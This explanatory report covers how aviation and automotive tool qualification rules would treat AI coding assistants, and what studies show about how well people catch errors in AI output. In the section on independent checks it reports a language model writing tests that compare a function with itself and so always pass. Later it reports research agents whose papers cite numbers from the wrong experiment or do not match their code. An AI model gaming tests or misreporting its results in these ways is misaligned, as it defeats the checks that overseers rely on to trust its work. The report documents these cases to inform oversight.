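When a tool does need qualification, the level depends partly on what the tool could do wrong. DO-178C has three criteria, which LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a company that sells testing tools, sets out roughly as follows:

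1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the company also uses the result to justify dropping or reducing some other step.
3. The tool could miss an error, but the company drops nothing else because of its result.

A tool's qualification level (TQL), one of five, also depends on how critical the aircraft software is, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effects would be minor.

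| Aircraft software | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its result replaces other steps | Tool could miss an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Level B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Level C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Level D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the strictest tool qualification level, with 76 objectives. TQL-5 has 14, and none of them concerns how the developer built the tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says most tools that need qualification are at TQL-5.

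The same tool can need different qualification levels in different projects. Suppose a program scans level A code for calculations that could produce a number too large to store. If the company still runs all its usual tests, the program needs TQL-5. If the company skips some of those tests because the scan found nothing, the program needs TQL-4. It is equally likely to miss an error in both cases, but in the second, fewer tests remain to catch it.

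### Confidence that someone will catch the error

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, a company assesses whether a tool's malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it could, the company then assesses how confident it is that it would prevent or detect the malfunction and the wrong output. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* gives three grades for this confidence, and the assessments determine which of three tool confidence levels applies.

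| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Confidence in preventing or detecting it | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Doesn't matter | 1 | None |
| Yes | High | 1 | None |
| Yes | Medium | 2 | Required |
| Yes | Low | 3 | Required |

Level 1 is the strictest level in aviation but the lightest in cars. According to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, a tool that could cause a fatal defect in a car can still be at level 1 if the "user's existing processes" are highly likely to detect all its potential errors. The user here is the company that builds the car or its parts, and its processes include automatic tests and human reviews.

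This rule comes closer than any covered so far to using the detection rate from the earlier formula for expected harm. But the standard doesn't define "high" confidence numerically, and its table, like the FDA's grid, leaves out the tool's own error rate. A tool that is wrong 20% of the time and one that is wrong 0.1% of the time could both be at level 1 if a company catches 95% of each tool's errors.

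### A coding assistant under both schemes

Suppose an AI assistant writes 1,000 functions for an aircraft's flight controls, which are level A software. Engineers review every function against its requirements, test the finished program and record the results, following the project's plan. The assistant could insert an error, and nobody can explain how its model works, but it needs no qualification because the engineers verify its output independently.

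If the company drops the reviews but keeps the tests, the assistant needs qualification at TQL-1, with all 76 objectives. The Forum for Aeronautical Software illustrates that level with almost the same case, in which a tool turns diagrams into level A source code and nobody reviews the code against the diagrams. The tests don't make up for the missing reviews, because DO-178C has separate objectives for checking the source code and for testing the program. Reviewing only half the functions wouldn't be enough either.

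If the assistant writes code for a car's brakes instead, the company has to judge how confident it is of catching errors. With full reviews and tests, it could argue that its confidence is high, which would put the assistant at level 1. Without the reviews, its confidence might fall to medium, and the assistant would need qualification at level 2. If the company also dropped the tests, the assistant would almost certainly be at level 3.

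Some invented numbers show why that judgement is hard. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 functions contain an error, the tests catch 80% of errors, and the reviews independently catch 60%. The tests alone would miss ten errors, and adding the reviews cuts that to four. ISO 26262 doesn't specify whether missing four errors in 50 is good enough for high confidence.

Under both schemes, the assistant loses its light treatment when the company drops the code reviews, even though the engineers are just as able to do them as before. By contrast, the software that ranks cancer drugs remains exempt from US device regulation even if no clinician ever opens a study report.

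### Who does the checking, and who can prove it

The FAA expects a company to plan and carry out activities that meet each objective, keep records of them, and hand over the supporting data on request. A company that relies on a tool therefore has to show that it checked the output, and it already answers to a regulator for the safety of its product. Neither a clinician who uses exempt software nor the software's maker has to show the FDA that the clinician checked the output.

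Qualification also applies to a particular use of a tool. DO-178C defines it for "a specific airborne system", so a tool qualified for one project isn't automatically acceptable in another. Vendors often sell packages of qualification evidence, but the buyer must still show that the package suits its own project. Tying qualification to a particular use avoids much of the difficulty of labelling a product "verifiable" when its users differ widely in what they can check.

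The approach can also be used outside aviation. *DO-330/ED-215*, by the programming-tool company AdaCore, explains that each industry can set its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification and then use DO-330 for the rest. Medicine could adopt the idea, although recording checks of thousands of one-off decisions would be harder for a hospital than recording checks of one program is for an aircraft maker.

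A record of a review still doesn't show that the reviewer was careful, since an engineer can sign off 60 functions in an hour. DO-178C requires developers of level A software to show that their tests exercised the code thoroughly, but it doesn't require a comparable measurement of reviewers, such as counting how many planted errors they find.

### AI tools in 2025 and 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to apply the same principle to AI. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If a company relies on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A company that checked only 100 of the assistant's 1,000 functions would not meet the condition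 of full verification.

The same paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. That question is about AI systems in general, but it would also be a good question about an engineer who has a few days to review 1,000 functions.

EASA hasn't yet turned its position on tools into detailed rules. Its first regulatory proposal on AI, published in November 2025, covers machine learning but leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by the agency's Southeast Asia representative, lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as separate work in a phase that runs until 2027.

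Standards bodies are also still writing rules for AI. A joint American and European committee, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), is writing a standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning, which is a different problem from using AI to write ordinary aircraft software. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but the date has since moved to the end of the year, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. The slides also mention a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

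For now, companies have to fit AI into rules written for more predictable software. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), who works for the software company Wind River, doubts that AI fits them well, because its results are probabilistic while qualification relies on predictable behaviour. He also asks whether anyone can estimate how many errors an AI tool will miss or how many false alarms it will raise. He concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes.

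Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible" for large language models. If that is right, the coding assistant in the example can't practically be qualified at TQL-1, and the company can't drop the reviews. Seres recommends tracking all AI-generated material and whether someone has reviewed it. Otherwise, a company could lose track of which code came from an unqualified tool.

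### Does it cost too much?

Drone makers have complained that tool qualification limits which tools they can use and holds back innovation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replies that qualification is less daunting than it looks, since most tools face only 14 objectives and many need no qualification. That answer is fair for a program that looks for errors, but much less reassuring for one that writes critical code. In a separate paper, the Forum says that for TQL-1 to TQL-4, a company must also qualify the tools used to build or verify the tool if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, those could include the software that selected its training data and the other models that graded its answers.

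The alternative is to keep checking everything, which limits how much time AI can save. If each review takes half an hour, reviewing 1,000 functions takes 500 hours, however quickly the assistant wrote them. But aviation engineers would also have to review level A code written by a colleague, so checking adds less work for them than for a clinician who could have made the decision herself. If a person needs three hours to write each function, the company still avoids up to 3,000 hours of writing.

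Automatic checks can reduce the work further. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DO-178C requires developers to define and follow coding standards. It used an analysis program to check five chatbots' code for detecting corrupted data against MISRA C++, a widely used coding standard. A company can qualify such a program at TQL-5 and use it on code from an unqualified AI. But code that follows every rule can still use the wrong formula, and developers need reviews, tests or, in some cases, machine-checked proofs to rule that out.

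### Are the checks independent?

AI makes it easy to produce checks that look independent but aren't. Seres describes an engineer who asks a language model to write tests for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The model writes a test that gets the expected temperature by calling the same function, so the test compares the function's answer with itself and passes even when the function is wrong.

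A less obvious failure occurs when a model misreads a requirement and then writes both the code and the tests from that misreading. Using a different model for the tests may help, but two models trained on similar data could make the same mistake.

Human reviews can also lose their independence. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to carry out certain checks. Suppose an engineer tells the assistant what to write and then reviews the result. If the assistant counts as the developer, her review looks independent, although she may have put her own misunderstanding into the instructions. The FAA's AI roadmap suggests a better reading. One of its principles is to treat AI as a tool and not as a human, which would make the engineer the developer and require a colleague to do the review.

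Losing the independence of one check can let through more errors than dropping another check entirely. In the earlier example, tests that caught 80% of errors and reviews that caught 60% let four errors through. If the assistant also wrote the tests, and they caught only 20% of errors because they repeated its mistakes, 16 would get through. Only 10 would get through if the project kept the good tests and dropped the reviews. Yet with the weaker tests, the project could still record that it had tested and reviewed all 1,000 functions.

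## Do people who can check an output catch its errors?

Unlike aviation companies, most people who use AI don't have to keep records of their checks, so the evidence about them comes from surveys, experiments and court cases. Anyone writing a rule that relies on users to stop errors has to estimate from this evidence both the share of outputs that users check and the share of errors they catch when they check. Many experiments measure only how often people accept a wrong output, so they don't show whether those people checked it and missed the error or didn't check it at all.

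### How often people check

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They didn't mention the answers' references to the students, but recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked on them. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were still satisfied, mostly giving scores above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, and the students may have checked less because they already knew some of the answers, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. But their task was to judge accuracy, so people who just want an answer probably check even less.

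Surveys also suggest that checking is uncommon. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users verified AI-generated content. In another, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much.

Professional training doesn't guarantee checking either. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference data into their papers without checking it, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers didn't check references thoroughly. Yet 41% of the researchers who used AI said they came across invented citations often or very often.

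### How many errors they catch

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside conventional sources. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

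*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given flawed advice on three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If all the harm came from those three cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so some never saw the errors. The physicians' AI training wasn't enough to prevent the harm, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

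*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring detection alone, because all the participants had to check the AI's sources. The 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Before they could change their own answer, they had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer. The software highlighted the relevant sentences for them.

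CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

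So examining the sources could make an error harder to catch. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that settles the question. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations, so some physicians may have rated a passage as supportive because CORA's answer had already persuaded them. Citations also helped physicians who started out wrong, who adopted CORA's correct answer 77% of the time when they saw support for it and 34% when they didn't.

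People also miss errors that take seconds to check. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting one.

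In one experiment, people who consulted a chatbot on puzzles accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time, even though few outputs are easier to verify. On puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, people with access to it were right 31.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for a separate group with no chatbot. They were also more confident (77% against 65%). The stakes were low, and people may have consulted the chatbot on the puzzles they found hardest.

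Earlier work on medical images found similar failures among specialists. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

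| Experiment | Users | Outcome counted | Share of wrong outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaw and Nave | People who consulted the chatbot | Rejected its answer | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | Rated the image correctly | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced radiologists | Rated the image correctly | 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | Rated the image correctly | 46% |
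| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians whose first answer was right | Kept that answer | 65% |

The 65% figure is the most favourable partly because it excludes physicians who were wrong to begin with and so were less likely to notice CORA's mistake.

If users stopped only 20% of errors, as in the table's first row, tool A's residual error in the earlier example would be 3.2% instead of 2.8%.

### Why errors get through

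Some of the failure to catch errors has little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whatever the label.

One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or answer one has just seen. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice,

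$$w=\frac{F-I}{A-I},$$

where $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is her final estimate. Suppose a pathologist thinks that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI system suggests 50%, and she settles on 40%. Then $w$ is 0.5. If 30% was right, she is now ten points off, even though she didn't accept the AI's figure.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The AI's estimate influenced the final figure almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. The experts performed better overall with AI, but in about 7% of assessments wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

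Time pressure can worsen people's results without making them follow wrong answers more often. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72%) as without it (75%). But when the chatbot was set to be wrong, its regular users solved 12% of puzzles with the time limit, compared with 20% without it. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts under time pressure didn't give up correct estimates more often, but made larger errors when they did. These results partly support the FDA's concern about urgent decisions, because they suggest that a hurried user may still reject a wrong answer but not have time to find the right one.

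A tool's good record also makes people check its output less. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain automation bias as a matter of attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People have limited attention, so it seems sensible to give less of it to a tool that is usually right. In Lijo's model of checking, that can be the right decision. It becomes dangerous when the tool is used on an unfamiliar kind of case and the user still relies on its record with familiar ones.

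Rare errors are hard to notice when you are looking carefully for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. Someone checking an AI summary for wrong doses could similarly fail to notice that it describes the wrong patient.

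The experiments are hard to apply to accurate tools because the tools they tested were often wrong. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study was set to be wrong about half the time, and the suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. People using a tool that is wrong once in 200 outputs have far less reason to stay alert, so they may well catch a smaller share of its errors.

### When explanations help

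Explanations don't always help users notice errors, though designers often hope they will. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with clinicians who received advice from a deliberately biased AI model. The advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

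Fok and Weld argue that such failures occur because most explanations describe how the AI system reached its answer, while the user needs a quick way to check whether the answer is right. They compare useful explanations to the solution of a hard mathematical problem, which is slow to find but fast to check. The five successes in their review came from tasks such as solving mazes and answering trivia questions. Even an incomplete explanation can help. They argue that drawing 90% of the path through a maze would probably still be useful, because the user would only have to work out the rest. An explanation also doesn't have to describe the AI's actual reasoning, as long as it points to something that settles the question.

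Some arithmetic shows how much depends on detection. Suppose an AI system is right 70% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If she accepts all its right answers, spots a share $d$ of its wrong ones and then solves those problems herself, her accuracy is

$$0.7+0.3\times d\times 0.8.$$

If she spots every error the AI makes, she is right 94% of the time, which is better than she or the AI would do alone. If she spots 20% of the errors, she is right about 75% of the time, which is worse than she would do without the AI. She has to spot about 42% of them to match her accuracy without it.

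The newer experiments support Fok and Weld's theory but also show its limits. Passages that merely concerned the right disease misled physicians, which makes sense because such passages don't verify CORA's answer. But most people in Shaw and Nave's study accepted wrong answers to puzzles like the bat-and-ball puzzle, whose answer anyone can verify, so an easy check helps only if people make it.

### Invented citations in court

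Lawyers have a professional duty to check that the cases they cite exist, the training to do so, and databases that usually let them do it in a minute or two. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill (2026).

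Not all of these people had a lawyer's skills. In an analysis that Willison (2025) quotes, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the US cases. But the database also includes plenty of professionals. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order. The database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI, and records two invented cases and two misrepresented ones. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

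Specialist software doesn't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a finding that legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinate (invent or misstate material) at rates of 17% to 33%. Such tools appear in several entries in Charlotin's database.

The database can't give a detection rate or a checking rate because it leaves out invented citations that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody caught. It also doesn't record how many filings people prepared with AI. If they prepared a million, 2,184 would be about 0.2%, but if they prepared 20,000, it would be about 11%. The growth could come from more use of AI, less careful use or more alert judges.

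The cases show that people with the duty, skill and means to check an output don't always catch its errors. Most of these lawyers probably never checked, since one search usually reveals that a cited case doesn't exist. A real case that doesn't support the lawyer's claim is harder to catch, because someone has to read it.

### Where review works, and how to improve it

Review can work well on tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, where a good explanation lets people see whether an answer is right. Even an AI system that is usually wrong can then help. In an example from Fok and Weld, a system is right only 10% of the time, but its users can always tell when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 82% of the time with its help.

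Ordinary practice also provides some reassuring evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which specialists received assessments from a chatbot that had interviewed their patients. Their clinical notes were barely distinguishable in a statistical test from those of doctors without the chatbot, so they don't seem to have copied its assessments. But the test didn't measure whether they noticed its mistakes.

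A tool can help on average even if its users catch few of its errors, because it is right more often than they are. This is a good reason to use the tool, but it doesn't show that users' checking justifies lighter regulation. A better sign that checking works is that people using the tool outperform the tool alone, but the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did not.

Several changes improve checking:

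- **Rewards and feedback.** In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20% for the others. Clinicians seldom get feedback that fast.
- **Warnings.** In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had received a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. Noticing some errors is much easier than catching most of them.
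- **Showing uncertainty.** *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that users of a plain chatbot checked right and wrong answers about equally often. When the chatbot showed how uncertain it was about particular relations in its answer, people clicked on links for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones.

Another common proposal is for the user to answer before seeing the AI's output, so she can compare the two answers and check where they disagree. This takes more effort and doesn't fully solve the problem. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, but when CORA was wrong, they still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared using AI as a first opinion with using it as a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis over conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI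 alone.

Motivation seems to matter as much as ability. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. People with access to it almost stopped admitting they didn't know an answer. When paid for accuracy, they asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, so they had been able to do better.

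### Should the law rely on human oversight at all?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and to blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works.

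One reply is that this evidence comes largely from tasks where nobody can verify the output. In their review, Fok and Weld list Green's own experiments with Yiling Chen, on pretrial detention and lending, among those whose explanations didn't enable verification. A pharmacist can compare a drug alert with a label, but an official has nothing to compare with a prediction of reoffending. This limits how far Green's critique applies, but in the puzzle experiments and the court cases, people also missed errors they could easily have found.

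Another reply is that human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price name several, including respect for the person affected and having someone to hold accountable. These purposes may justify a right to a human decision, as under the GDPR, but they don't make a wrong output less likely to cause harm.

Weak review can still be better than none. Stopping 20% of tool A's errors cuts residual error from 4% to 3.2%. But if regulators relax their scrutiny because users can check, and the tool's error rate rises to 5% as a result, that benefit is lost. Users would then be using wrong outputs 4% of the time, the same rate as under the stricter rules with no human review.

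## What happens to checking as outputs grow longer and combine more sources?

Most of the experiments so far gave people one answer to check, such as a diagnosis or the solution to a puzzle. AI agents now also write long reports. To answer a question, a "deep research" agent searches the web repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes up the results with citations, often in minutes. The oncologist's 20-page treatment review is one such report.

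Suppose a report makes 200 factual claims, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the report contains at least one error is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%.$$

Checking all 200 claims in the report at two minutes each takes 6 hours 40 minutes. A reader with one hour can check 30. If two of the 200 are wrong and she picks her 30 at random, she has about a 28% chance of checking at least one of the wrong claims and about a 2% chance of checking both.

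### Does the example flatter the reader?

The 28% figure assumes that she recognises every error she examines. If she recognises only 60% of them, her chance of catching at least one drops to 17%. Two minutes is also very little time to open a source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Finally, the example assumes that every error appears on the page as a separate claim that some source can settle.

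In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts check such reports. They recruited PhD-level specialists, who proposed questions from their own fields and then checked claims in the reports that AI agents wrote in response. Some of these claims were hidden tests, for which the researchers already knew the correct verdict. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

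The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 were deliberately false. The specialists caught between 53% and 73% of these false claims, depending on how they did on the true ones.

The 1% error rate is probably optimistic too. In the same study, 27% of the real claims in the test set were unsupported, though the researchers had deliberately sampled important and risky ones. A very bad report is easier to detect. If 54 of the 200 claims were wrong, a reader who checked 30 would find about eight of them and could reject the report. The same one-hour check is a poor way to confirm that a fairly good report is accurate.

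A sensible expert wouldn't choose claims at random, as the example assumes. If the report's recommendation depends on 20 of the 200 claims, she can check all 20 in 40 minutes. This is the best way to use an hour, but it works only if she can identify those 20 claims, and if the claims and their sources are enough to settle whether the recommendation is right.

### When the source exists but doesn't support the claim

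*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. For example, a real trial might support a claim about a drug but still be a poor guide for a patient much older than its participants.

Whether a cited work exists is the easiest of these to check, yet people often don't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were to nonexistent works. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

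Checking whether sources support an output takes longer when the output is longer and combines more of them. In 2023, Liu and colleagues audited commercial search engines that use AI to write answers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in those answers.

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built SourceCheckup and used it to test five models on 1,200 medical questions, which produced over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 judged whether each source supported the statement, and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Even when the links worked and the model had retrieved documents before writing its answer, the sources didn't always fully support it.

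In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a preprint, Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to specialist research tools and GPT-4, then reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained wrong information or falsely asserted that a source supported a point. Westlaw's AI tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools.

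Deep research reports have the same problem on a larger scale. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions and compared each cited claim with its source page. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

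These figures may be too harsh. An AI judge decided whether each page supported the claim, and failed claims when the evidence was missing or uncertain, not only when it was contradictory. If a passage had one citation at the end, the researchers also applied it to the uncited sentences before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, which supplied some of the same questions, found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% for Claude with search. The gap is too large to put much weight on any single percentage. But even at 94%, a report with 200 cited claims would contain 12 that their sources don't support.

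A claim may be true even if its citation doesn't support it. A reader who discovers such a citation has to check the claim elsewhere, which takes longer than if the citation had been good.

A source that partly supports a claim is harder to catch than a plainly irrelevant one. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, examined 4,649 real citations from three open models. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. A reader can usually reject a paper about the wrong disease by its title, but she has to read the paper to notice that it supports the claim only for severe cases.

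Busy readers may not compare an answer with its sources. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians described checking answers by gut feeling, rereading them, asking the model more questions, and looking at how reliable the cited sources were. Even when a source is reliable, the model may have misreported it.

The same mismatch occurs when an agent reports its own experiments. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and had nine AI agents attempt each one. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 resulting papers on integrity, most often because the paper didn't match the agent's code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Some were unsupported, and about four in five of those appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different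 experiment, measure or run.

A reader who checks a number only by searching for it can miss that it has been misattributed. If a paper reports 91.4% accuracy on new data, the reader might find 91.4% in the results files and accept the claim, even though that figure is the model's accuracy on its training data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that testing only whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones.

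### More sources, worse support

Onweller and colleagues tested whether agents that read more also cite more accurately. They varied how many times two models could use tools such as web search. The table shows the share of cited claims that the sources supported.

| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
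| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were relevant. So a reader who clicked on a few links to check that they led to relevant pages would have noticed no difference between the best reports and the worst.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, since a model with more material is more likely to mix up which source contained what. Alternatively, longer searches may lead models to make more specific claims, which fewer sources state outright. Both models are several releases old, but the fall is steep enough, especially for GPT-5.4, that a long list of sources shouldn't reassure anyone by itself.

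### Conclusions that appear in no source

A report's conclusion can be wrong even if all 200 of its claims are correct and every citation supports its claim. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the main challenge of deep research as reconciling and organising sources, rather than looking up scattered facts. The oncologist's review, for example, requires weighing 60 papers against each other.

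Claims of this kind often have no citation, as Huang and colleagues point out, because the agent assembled them from several documents. Adding citations wouldn't help much. If the review cited all 60 papers after its recommendation, the oncologist would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Any of the 1,770 possible pairs of papers might conflict. Most pairs won't matter, but she has to understand the papers to know which do.

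Two AI-run research projects show how correct results can lead to a bad conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

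The agent behind the lower-scoring paper searched inside a model that works on tables of data for signs that new data differed from what the model was built for. It tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents had supplied code to reproduce every result, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. So someone could have rerun everything and got the same numbers without finding the main problem.

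Nguyen could see it because he had spent months on the same question. A reader without that background would have seen a paper full of reproducible results and had little reason to think other signals were worth trying.

### What a report leaves out

When a report omits something, the reader has no claim to check. The oncologist would have to search the literature herself to discover that the review missed three important trials, and that search is much of the work she wanted the agent to do. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed and Banerjee, 2026) argues that a careful reader's main work is tracing claims to passages and finding out what the agent ignored and where the evidence conflicts.

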